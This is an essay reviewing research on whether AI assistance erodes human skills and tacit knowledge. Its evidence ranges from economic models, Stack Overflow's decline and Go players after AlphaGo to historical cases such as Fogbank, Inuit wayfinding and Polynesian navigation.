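Here *a* is the AI's contribution regardless of who uses it, and *b* is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. The term *g* reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first, so each further task gains them less. (Caosun and Aral write α and β for *a* and *b*, which are unrelated to Henrich's α and β.) Skill drifts towards 1 − *u*, so someone who hands over a quarter of the work ends up with three quarters of their potential skill.

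Take the simplest case, in which *a*, *b* and *g* are all 1 and the gap between current and eventual skill closes at 30% a year. The AI adds to output at once, while the skill drains away over several years. With a yearly discount rate *r*, the most profitable share to hand over is

*u* = ½ × [1 − 0.3/(*r* + 0.3)]

A worker planning a long career might discount the future at 10% a year. Caosun and Aral use a rate of 33% for a manager who expects to stay three years. The table shows the results on a scale where never using AI equals 100, assuming that the worker's rewards rise and fall with output.

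| Who decides | Work handed to AI | Output at first | Output in the long run | Skill in the long run | Total value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The worker | 12.5% | 110.9 | 98.4 | 87.5 | 101.6 |
| The manager | 26.2% | 119.3 | 93.1 | 73.8 | 99.7 |

Even the worker accepts lower output in the long run, because the early gains are worth more than the later losses. The manager leaves before most of the losses arrive, so they hand twice as much work to the AI. The manager's choice leaves the worker slightly worse off than if the firm had never bought the AI, which is called the augmentation trap. The trap is worse if skill has value that the firm doesn't count, such as helping the worker find another job.

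Beginners face a greater danger when AI helps unskilled people more than skilled ones (*b* below 1). Less skilled people then hand over more work, which lowers their skill and gives them reason to hand over even more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers who start with more than a third of their potential skill eventually reach their full potential, while those who start below that threshold eventually lose all their skill. The threshold is higher when the manager is more short-sighted. Because most beginners start with little skill, the same tool could leave experts' skill intact but keep beginners from becoming skilled enough to replace them.

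The model assumes that time spent with AI teaches nothing, however people use it. The trials in which pupils got hints instead of answers suggest otherwise, and AI that taught while it helped would weaken the trap.

### From one worker to a whole workforce

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends an early version of this model, which Caosun and Aral have since revised, to a firm with junior and senior workers. Juniors do the tasks that AI can largely handle, and seniors do those that need judgement. As tacit knowledge becomes codified, mostly because the companies that sell AI learn from all their customers, AI gradually takes over more of the seniors' tasks.

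In Catrinescu's main scenario, the number of juniors the firm needs falls until 2027, then partly recovers because juniors with AI take over work that seniors used to do. Output doesn't suffer until 2032, when the firm no longer has enough seniors. The loss reaches 1.5% of the firm's work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. In the long run the firm needs 74% as many seniors as it had in 2022, but its training can sustain only 37%.

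In this model, the shortage arises because people become senior only by practising without AI on work that AI can't do. As AI improves, less of that work remains, and what remains is the hardest. Beginners used to start with routine work and move on to harder work, but now they would have to start with work that is already difficult. If the firm deliberately gives juniors some of this work and accepts lower quality for a while, the number of seniors recovers to within 2% of what the firm needs.

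The dates are best read as an illustration, because Catrinescu sets the pace of AI adoption in advance and says nobody has measured how fast tacit knowledge becomes codified. Catrinescu also assumes fixed wages, whereas in reality a shortage of seniors would push up their pay and give firms and beginners more reason to invest in training. Some firms may also act early. Catrinescu cites IBM's announcement that it would triple US entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff.

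Other firms may prefer to hire people whom IBM has trained. In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture. A firm that cuts a junior post keeps the whole saving, while every firm that later needs an expert shares the cost. This is the problem Gary Becker identified, extended to a whole profession. Lovett presents the depletion of whole professions as a prediction and says no one has observed it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom also found that communities have often protected real pastures and fisheries by agreeing on who may use them and penalising those who take too much.

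### Who would go on learning anyway?

Everyone in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is the same age and wants the same thing. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older people whose work is to keep knowledge alive. The essay draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that grandmothers shaped human evolution by providing for the young. Senior doctors who write standards and train juniors don't do it to solve their own next case, so good AI advice on cases gives them no reason to stop. If the model includes even a few such people, general knowledge can't fall to zero.

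Robbins is right about the mathematics, but even with a floor under its knowledge, a community could settle far below the level it started from. It also needs new experts. Today's senior experts learned by doing the work that AI now does, and if few beginners follow them, their contribution will last only until they retire.

People also learn out of curiosity or professional pride, or because a licence requires it. Motives like these keep effort steady when its reward falls, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (a different paper from Lovett's, despite the title). Collapse needs an elasticity above 4, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity for any profession. They accept that medicine's long compulsory training probably makes effort less elastic there. People may also spend the time AI saves them on harder problems, and if that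 work adds to general knowledge, the stock could grow. Kallel and El Louadi think good evidence of such a shift would refute the central mechanism.

Another reply is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. It already does this where a computer can check the results, as in formal proofs and the search for faster algorithms. Acemoglu and colleagues model this as a steady supply of new knowledge that needs no human effort. In their model, the stock of shared knowledge then can't end up at zero, and it is larger the more the AI discovers. But more accurate advice on individual cases still reduces what people contribute, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

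Cai argues that this will be much harder for AI in most professional work, because nobody learns quickly or clearly whether a diagnosis or a legal strategy was right. In Cai's model, making AI twenty times better at processing data hardly helps, because most of the data repeat earlier AI output. That limit may not hold for AI systems that run their own experiments. Collins and colleagues found that an AI able to learn directly from the world raised everyone's knowledge if it was usually right, but lowered that knowledge if it was often wrong and people didn't check.

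### The fall of Stack Overflow

The clearest sign that people are contributing less in public comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) takes its count of new questions from the site's own database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
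| 2022 (ChatGPT came out on 30 November) | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT's release. Questions had been falling faster since June 2020, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, and they dropped by 28% between 2020 and 2022. Many users also found the site's moderators hostile. But AI very probably sped up the decline. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that compared Stack Overflow with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Relative to these, activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on topics that ChatGPT handles well.

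This fits one step in the argument, that people stop adding to shared knowledge because they can solve their own problems privately, but it doesn't show that shared knowledge is shrinking. PPC Land points out that the figures count only new questions, not how many people still read the archive of about 24 million. Many of the missing questions may have been ones already answered. Programmers may also be reasoning as much as before, but in private chats and company documents. Some of that reasoning could still reach other people through AI systems that learn from it, though a beginner could no longer read how an expert worked the problem out.

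The figures also don't show whether programmers know less. To find out, researchers could look at faults that first appeared after 2022 in new programming tools, and compare how long correct public explanations took to appear with the time taken for similar faults ten years earlier. They could also ask programmers to solve the newer faults without AI.

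## Can machines keep know-how and teach it back to people?

Programmers who no longer explain things on Stack Overflow may now be explaining some of them to AI systems. If those systems keep what they take in and can teach it to beginners, a profession could lose many of its human teachers without losing its skills. AI might even find better ways of working and pass those on. The best evidence for this comes from the board game Go.

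### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It had first learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It played itself 4.9 million times in three days, rediscovered strategies that people had developed and then found better ones.

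Human players then improved too. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. By this measure, professionals hardly improved from 1950 to 2016, then improved sharply.

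They also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first unfamiliar move in a game was 0.61 percentage points worse for the player than a familiar move. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, even though familiar moves had also improved.

Professionals could have achieved some of this by memorising the AI's moves, but they also seem to have learned something general. Shin and colleagues looked at moves that memory can't explain. Play improved even among moves that differed from KataGo's choice and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's line. It also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which time almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before.

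The study has no comparison group, because AI reached all professionals at about the same time. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found that one change in human play began well before AlphaGo. They measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. In professional games this was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level. Earlier, weaker Go programs appeared at about the time the rise began, but timing alone can't show that they caused it. More complex games aren't necessarily better. Beginners' games score high on the same measure, and professionals still make more errors as the fights accumulate, which engines mostly avoid.

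Some Go players and fans complain that AI has made openings uniform. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, the top-ranked professional, Shin Jin-seo, picks the AI's move more than 37% of the time. That is weak evidence of uniformity, because about 40% of the moves in the 1950–2021 sample matched KataGo's choice. But *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found a similar narrowing on an online chess platform, where the variety of strategies across players fell as people used AI analysis more. This narrowing is compatible with the rise in novelty, because if everyone replaces the old openings with the same new ones, their games will differ from past games but resemble each other.

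People still play chess and Go professionally, even though machines have surpassed them at both games. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. By 2026 Shin Jin-seo needed a handicap to play KataGo, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports, but he still made his living from Go. Spectators want to watch people compete, and players have to choose their own moves in a tournament, so beginners still have a reason to learn and still practise the hard parts.

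A company that needs a contract reviewed has no such reason to prefer a human. Go is good evidence that AI can improve a skill people keep practising, but it isn't evidence of whether people will keep practising other skills.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Professional Go players worked out for themselves what to learn from AI. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find knowledge inside a machine and teach it to people directly. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing itself.

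The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They then gave positions illustrating these concepts to four leading grandmasters, let them study AlphaZero's calculations, and tested them on new positions. The results below are numbers of positions, calculated from the published percentages.

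| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

One concept combined restricting the opponent's pieces with improving one's own. In one line of play, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, with no immediate win, because the black king will be exposed later. Before studying this concept, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four positions, and afterwards in two of four.

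The numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one position. Nobody took the test without the lesson, so scores may have risen because the later positions were easier. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters to work out from examples what the positions had in common, so they never had to put the concepts into words. Polanyi similarly thought that pupils fill the gap that every instruction leaves. Words may now help too, since *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that superhuman game-playing models can explain their moves in English.

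### Spreading the habits of the best workers

AI can also pass on skills that some people already have. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant was trained on past conversations, along with data on their outcomes and on which agents were top performers. It suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore.

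Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, and their language became more like that of the best agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it kept part of their gain, so they had learned something from it.

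Here the AI seems to have passed on know-how that the best agents might have struggled to put into a manual. It could because the work consisted of written conversations and the company could see how each one ended. The skill also takes months rather than years to learn.

The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. They had supplied the examples everyone else learned from, but they got no extra reward for finding new solutions. If they came to rely on the assistant's suggestions, its next version would have less to learn from.

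### When people keep a machine's discovery

The Go players and support agents learned directly from the AI. For a skill to last, they would also have to pass it on to other people. Levin Brinkmann's group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development has run two experiments on whether people do this, with opposite results.

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people looked for profitable routes through small networks in which each move gained or lost points. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large loss, even when bigger gains follow. The players were in chains of eight, and each watched the previous player's route before choosing their own. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm that was more willing than people to accept losses.

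On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person immediately after the algorithm in a chain scored about 31 points more than people at the same stage of all-human chains. The next person's gain of about 13 points was not statistically significant, and later players gained nothing. The researchers had expected the benefit to last. It disappeared because people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human whose route had scored equally well. Distrust of machines can't explain this, because people didn't know which routes came from the algorithm. They were also less likely to copy human routes that included large losses.

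The second experiment gave a machine's discovery a better chance. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) divided 1,155 people among 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach moves worth 400 points each. Only one of the 600 players in the all-human populations discovered it. In the other 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had already found it.

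| | 2022 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people could learn from | The previous player | A choice of five players, with their scores |
| How they learned | Watched one route for 15 seconds | Watched and repeated routes through four networks |
| What they had to keep | A route through one network | A rule that worked on new networks |
| What happened | The gain soon disappeared | 9 of 15 populations kept the strategy to the end |

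In the 2025 experiment, 90% of the first people who could choose a teacher chose a machine, mostly because the machines had the best scores. About 30% to 50% of players in each later generation could describe the strategy in writing, so they evidently understood it and weren't just repeating moves.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people keep a machine's discovery if it is hard for them to find, easy enough to learn, and clearly better than what they already do. These conditions may rarely occur together. In pilot tests, people found the simpler strategies without help and couldn't learn the ones that needed long, exact sequences. The researchers designed the final task to fall between these extremes.

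Even then, six of the 15 populations lost the strategy within three generations of first learning it from the machines, or about 16% of the remaining populations per generation. At that rate, only about three of the 15 would still have it after ten generations, though populations in which many people know a strategy should lose it more slowly. The treadmill model also predicts that groups of eight learners will be vulnerable to such losses.

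But the machines were present only in the first generation. In a simulation from the 2022 study, groups kept more of the benefit if they met algorithms repeatedly rather than once. Outside the laboratory, people can keep consulting a machine whenever their own version of a skill gets worse. The machine's value then depends on how well it retains the skill.

### Machines as a store of culture

*Machine culture*, co-written by Joseph Henrich, names this mixture of human and machine learning. It defines machine culture as culture that machines generate or help to pass on, and argues that AI affects all three parts of cultural evolution. AI creates new variants, as AlphaGo did, transmits what people know, and influences which variants people adopt, for example by recommending some videos over others.

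On this view, a language model stores knowledge as a book does, but can also answer questions and teach. That could slow the losses from imperfect copying. But Brinkmann and colleagues warn that language models represent poorly documented languages and communities badly, and could erode what little record of them exists. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a related view, that large models reproduce incomplete versions of their training texts.

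Le worked out what happens when each model learns partly from the previous model's output. Let *q* be the share of some body of knowledge that the current model holds. The next model will hold

φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − *u*) × *q*

Here φ (phi) is the chance that new human text supplies a given item. If it doesn't, the next model can still get the item from the current model's output if the current model holds it (*q*), the copy preserves it (σ, sigma), and it is still true (1 − *u*, where *u* is the chance that it has changed).

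If people supply nothing new, φ is zero, and each generation keeps only a fraction of what the last one held. In the experiment with Darwin's book, only 20% of the rarer words were left after twelve generations. When 30% of each new training text came from the book, 75% were present at the end. More than half of those would have been there anyway, because the new text alone contained 40% of the rarer words. With φ at 0.40 and a final share of 0.75, the formula implies that copying preserved about 78% of the remaining words in each generation.

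This formula treats every word as equally easy to lose, although a word that appears once is easier to lose than one that appears ten times. Le therefore made a separate prediction from word frequencies alone, which matched the results to within three percentage points.

Keeping all the past data avoided the loss, which is a strong argument for archives. But the knowledge of most professions changes over time, unlike the book.

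To study change, Le invented 2,000 people, gave each a city, and had some of them change cities between generations. A small language model learned their cities from a mix of 30% up-to-date human text and 70% text from the previous model. The table shows how often the model gave the right city.

| Training | Nobody moves | 40% move each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Only up-to-date human text | 55% | 53% |
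| Mixed text, continuing from the previous model | 65% | 28% |
| Mixed text, starting afresh each time | 19% | 12% |

When nobody moved, a model that built on its predecessor did better than one trained only on new human text, because it had accumulated more information. When people moved often, that accumulated information became a handicap, and the model gave an out-of-date city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the model trained only on new text. A model that builds on its predecessor might therefore be good for preserving a traditional craft, but less suited to preserving the treatment of a disease that evolves.

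### Who supplies the new knowledge?

People write the new text that keeps these models accurate, and they may stop finding things out if they can ask a model instead. Le combined the two processes, using the logic of Rogers' paradox. If finding out costs 0.3 of what the answer is worth, people stop switching to the model once it is right only 70% of the time. To keep it that accurate, some people must still be learning for themselves:

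share of people who learn for themselves = (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *u*)σ) / [(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*)(1 − (1 − *c*)σ)]

Here *c* is the cost of finding out and *s* is the share of training text that models write directly. The table uses this formula with *c* = 0.3.

| What happens between one model and the next | People who must still learn for themselves |
|---|---|
| Copying is perfect and 5% of facts change | 12% |
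| Copying loses 10% and nothing changes | 19% |
| Copying loses 10% and 5% of facts change | 29% |
| The same, with models writing half of the text | 58% |

Unless copying is perfect, someone must therefore keep putting effort into learning, even in a world that never changes. A complete archive could reduce that effort to almost nothing, but it can't remove the effort of keeping up with change, which falls on whoever discovers that the old answer is wrong. The more text models write, the more people it takes to keep the mixture of human and model text accurate.

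Le checked these results by simulation but not with real users, and the percentages depend on the chosen costs. The calculation also assumes that new information comes only from people. AlphaGo Zero is an exception because a computer can apply the rules of Go and determine who won, so its owners paid for computing time but didn't need anyone to write anything down.

### How much tacit knowledge can machines capture?

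Even a perfect archive preserves only what people put into it. Recordings can add a good deal to what experts write. Collins identified kinds of knowledge that people pass on through personal contact. Among these, video suits things that someone can demonstrate but not describe. It also helps with details that nobody thought to mention, since learners can rewatch the recording to look for them.

Things experts do without realising they matter are harder to record. A film of the TEA laser would not have shown the inductance of its transformer, and a sensor would have recorded it only if somebody had decided to measure it. Software can sometimes find the important detail by comparing many successes and failures, as the customer-support system apparently did with agents' phrasing. That company had a huge number of conversations to learn from, whereas Collins found only twelve laboratories that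 had a TEA laser or were trying to build one.

A surgical robot falls between these cases. Its logs record the surgeon's movements, and hospitals could collect logs from thousands of operations. But the logs leave out other parts of the skill, such as what the surgeon noticed and which dangers they avoided. The patient's recovery also depends on much besides the operation.

AI that practises for itself can develop its own tacit knowledge, so it doesn't need to capture an expert's. It does need a task that it can attempt millions of times, cheaply and safely, with a clear result each time. Go and chess meet these conditions and surgery on living patients doesn't, although a good enough simulator could supply some of the practice. Teaching a nervous apprentice or calming a grieving family is harder still to learn this way, because people would have to agree on what counts as success.

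A skill that a machine develops in this way may also be of little use to human learners. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists use its predictions, but its success has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold, whereas AlphaGo changed how professionals see a Go board.

How much people can learn from a machine probably depends on how much they already know. Support agents could learn from their assistant within weeks because the skill was close to what they could already do. AlphaZero's ideas were much further from ordinary play, and Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because they could understand those ideas from a few examples. A beginner shown the same queen sacrifice would not see the reason for it. If a profession had no highly skilled people left, its machines might still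 hold the skill, but fewer people could learn it from them.

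## Does it matter if a skill survives only in machines?

People have let many skills go without much regret. Engineers calculated with slide rules until pocket calculators replaced them in the 1970s, and hardly any engineer today can use a slide rule. It is hard to name anything engineers can no longer build as a result. Calculators in schools caused more worry. Richard Smith and Arafat Kabir write in Work Shift that students with steady access to calculators generally tried more ways to solve problems. But mental arithmetic suffered when students got calculators before they had learned the basics.

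Keeping a skill alive also has a cost. By late 2026, AI systems outperform people at many skilled tasks, so a firm that keeps its staff in practice may have to accept slower or worse work from them. Beginners have limited time too, and years spent on an old technique are years not spent on a new one. Anyone who wants people to keep a skill therefore needs a reason, and at least one of these conditions should hold:

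- The machine can fail, or somebody can withdraw it.
- People need the skill to check the machine's work.
- Learning the skill is the route to another skill that people still need.
- People value the skill for itself.

Calculators largely avoid all four. Many companies make them, and someone whose calculator breaks can buy another. But calculators don't teach people to estimate, as slide rules did. A slide rule doesn't show where the decimal point goes, so its users had to estimate the size of every answer in their heads. Engineers still need that habit to notice when they have pressed a wrong key.

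The four cases below took place without modern AI, and in two of them no machine took over the skill, but they show how much people can recover from records once the practitioners have gone.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American submarines. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and then dismantled nearly all of the plant. The Fogbank already in the warheads kept working, so for years nobody needed to know how to make more.

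In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend their lives and needed a new supply. By then the agency had few records of the process, and almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The NNSA saw the danger and planned to finish a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the NNSA temporarily moved the pilot plant's money to other warheads. It dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

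In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The cost overrun was $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

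TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains what had gone wrong, drawing on an article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank came out purer than the original. But the warhead needed the old impurity, so they had to change the process to put it back. Like the transformer in Collins's laser study, the impurity was a detail whose importance the instructions didn't mention.

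The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the trouble to the normal difficulty of starting complex production from nothing, though it accepted that losing experienced staff had made this harder. The Center itself blamed bad management rather than a lack of expertise. The auditors' findings partly support this, since the new plant's late opening accounts for almost exactly the year that the programme lost. But the NNSA needed those two years of trial production because its experienced people had gone. Both explanations can be true. The records evidently gave the staff a starting point but left out some things that mattered.

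Fogbank also shows how hard it can be to check a substitute for something people no longer make. The Navy preferred the original because it had a record of successful nuclear tests. In 2000, computer models could not show conclusively that the substitute would behave the same way.

### Could people "uninvent" nuclear weapons?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued, more than a decade before the Fogbank delay, that people could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons altogether. Codified knowledge that exists in many copies is safe unless society breaks down, but tacit knowledge can die out if experts have nobody to pass it to. If all design and production stopped for about two generations, a country that wanted these weapons might have to reinvent them, even if it still had the documents.

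Part of the evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By April 1943 physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb well enough to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as learning to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles. In 18 months the laboratory supplied more than 20,000 castings for tests and rejected many more.

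MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, as MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines*. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out important physics. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of the explosion came within 25% of it. They developed their judgement by comparing many such predictions with real test results.

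The word "uninvent" is too strong, and the argument has three qualifications. People starting again would know that the task was possible, which nobody knew for certain in 1943. They could borrow skills from nuclear power and from work with conventional explosives. They might also build a cruder weapon by a simpler route. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a new programme and gives others more time to detect it.

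The part of their research most relevant to AI concerns a three-year pause in US nuclear testing that began in 1958. Designers relied more on their computer programs and trusted them more, especially once some senior staff had left. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. Their confidence had grown while they couldn't check whether it was justified. These are memories from about thirty years later, but the prediction did fail.

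Few people would want the skill of building nuclear weapons to survive for its own sake, and some hope it won't. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

### Inuit wayfinding after GPS

Igloolik is an Inuit community on a small island in the Canadian Arctic, where ice covers the sea for much of the year and the land has few landmarks. Hunters there traditionally travelled without maps or instruments. They named 16 bearings after four winds. Because the wind can shift without a traveller noticing, they steered by snowdrifts that the prevailing wind had shaped. *Satellite Culture*, by Aporta and Higgs, describes how boys learned by travelling with older relatives, who asked them during tea breaks where various places lay.

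The first GPS receivers reached Igloolik in the mid-1990s. About 40 hunters owned one in 1998, and a few years later most people could at least borrow one from a relative. Aporta and Higgs describe a 17-year-old whose father sent him to find a broken snowmobile, giving him directions by place names and winds. He searched all afternoon and came home without finding it. The next day he took a map printed from Aporta's GPS record and went straight to it.

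In a blizzard rescue that went differently, searchers were following a GPS receiver in a straight line to where they hoped to find a missing traveller. An elder named Alianakuluk realised that the line would take them through ridges of broken ice and perhaps to the edge of the floe. He took the lead, used the snowdrifts to navigate around the danger and brought the group to the right place.

The GPS position was correct in both stories, but the rescuers also needed knowledge of the ice, which hunters used to pick up while learning to find their way. Ikummaq, another experienced hunter, explained that when an elder gives a location, he or she also describes everything a traveller will meet before reaching it. Learning wayfinding therefore also teaches people to travel safely. GPS can replace wayfinding, but it doesn't teach them to do that.

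Elders admired GPS but worried that receivers break, that young people might not learn the old methods, and that inexperienced hunters might follow a straight line onto thin ice. In winter the screen freezes within seconds, and users have to keep the batteries warm under their clothes. Experienced hunters combined GPS with the old methods. In another blizzard, an elder used his own knowledge to lead a hunting party to the right lake, then asked a companion with GPS to find the cabin on its shore.

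GPS was only one cause of the change. Canadian government programmes had already moved families into a settlement, and schools and jobs left less time for travel. Snowmobiles were faster and noisier than dog teams, which made it harder to teach on the way. Aporta and Higgs argue that GPS solved problems these changes had created, such as having to hunt at weekends whatever the weather. GPS may also have let less experienced people keep hunting with less risk of getting lost.

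Igloolik's knowledge was weakening but had not disappeared, and people recorded it while the experts were alive. Aporta used a GPS receiver to plot 400 place names and 37 trails (*New ways of mapping*). Aporta (2005) describes a CD-ROM that the local high school was trying out, with photographs of horizons and recordings of people describing trails. The local research centre also used young people's interest in GPS to introduce them to the older methods in a course. Aporta and Higgs think the course increased interest in both, but nobody formally evaluated it. Their fieldwork dates from around 2000, and they didn't test how well people could travel without GPS.

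### A navigator from Satawal

Voyages between Hawaii and Tahiti ended in about the 14th century, according to the Polynesian Voyaging Society. Hawaiians kept stories of the voyages but lost the ability to navigate over such distances. Ships with instruments later crossed the same waters, so nobody needed the old skill to make the journey.

In the 1970s the Polynesian Voyaging Society built a double-hulled canoe, *Hōkūleʻa*, to show that the voyages had been possible. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, it was a modern reconstruction in fibreglass and plywood. The society asked Mau Piailug, from the small Micronesian island of Satawal, to navigate. He had begun learning as a boy in his father's canoe. In 1976 he guided *Hōkūleʻa* 2,300 miles to Tahiti without instruments. The society's *Ku Holo Mau / Sail On, Sail Always, Sail Forever* calls this the first such voyage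 on the route in over 600 years.

The voyage showed that the method worked, but the Hawaiians still couldn't navigate that way themselves. A second attempt in 1978 ended within hours when the canoe capsized, and crew member Eddie Aikau died. Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian who was trying to become a navigator, later said the group had realised it did not know enough. He persuaded Piailug to break with custom and teach an outsider, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Legacy Continues*.

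Piailug came back year after year to teach. In 1980 Thompson navigated to Tahiti in 33 days and home in 24. The Polynesian Voyaging Society reports that Piailug sailed with him but would have stepped in only if he saw serious danger, and that an escort boat went with them. Thompson then taught others, and schools in Hawaii now teach his system.

Thompson's system combines traditional principles with modern science, so it is not exactly what his ancestors knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi make a similar point about archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. Nobody can be sure that they work as the original toolmakers did. The difference in Thompson's method wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to reach Tahiti, but it might matter to someone who values the skill as an inheritance.

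If the revival had come a few decades later, the Hawaiians might have found no one to ask. Piailug went through the traditional initiation for navigators in 1951, and nobody else in the region did so for the next 39 years.

In all these recoveries, something survived besides written records. The NNSA had a pilot plant to experiment in, Igloolik had its elders, and Hawaii found a teacher from a related tradition, much as the Polar Inuit relearned kayak-making from visitors. None of these cases shows how long recovery takes when only documents remain, or when a machine holds the skill and has to teach it.

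### If AI stopped working

A war, an extreme solar storm or a large cyberattack could disable AI along with much else. The survivors would need people who could grow food, clean water, treat injuries and repair the power grid. The ability to read a medical scan would be of little use, at least until the scanners were working again. The risk of such a disaster is therefore a reason for people to keep certain basic skills, but not every skill.

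It may not take many people to keep a skill alive among humans. In a made-up example, each expert trains two beginners every five years and everyone stays in the trade, so the number of experts triples every five years. The table shows how long it takes to reach at least 10,000 experts.

| Experts at the start | Beginners each expert trains at a time | Years to reach 10,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
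| 1,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 100 | 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 2 | 35 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 |

Having a tenth as many experts delays recovery by ten years, a long time to wait for clean water, but doesn't prevent it. With no experts, people have to start from records or reinvent the skill. The example also assumes that beginners learn everything their teachers know. The treadmill model suggests that a group of ten would lose some of a difficult skill each time they passed it on.

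If an AI tutor let each expert train twenty beginners instead of two, recovery would take ten years instead of 25, as the last row shows. The AI would have to survive the catastrophe, though. A model stored on a local computer needs no internet connection or supplier, and people could keep copies in many places. But it does need electricity and working chips, and the chips would be very hard to replace if the factories that make them had stopped. The trials of AI tutors tested mostly codified knowledge, so the surviving experts would probably still have to teach much of the practical work.

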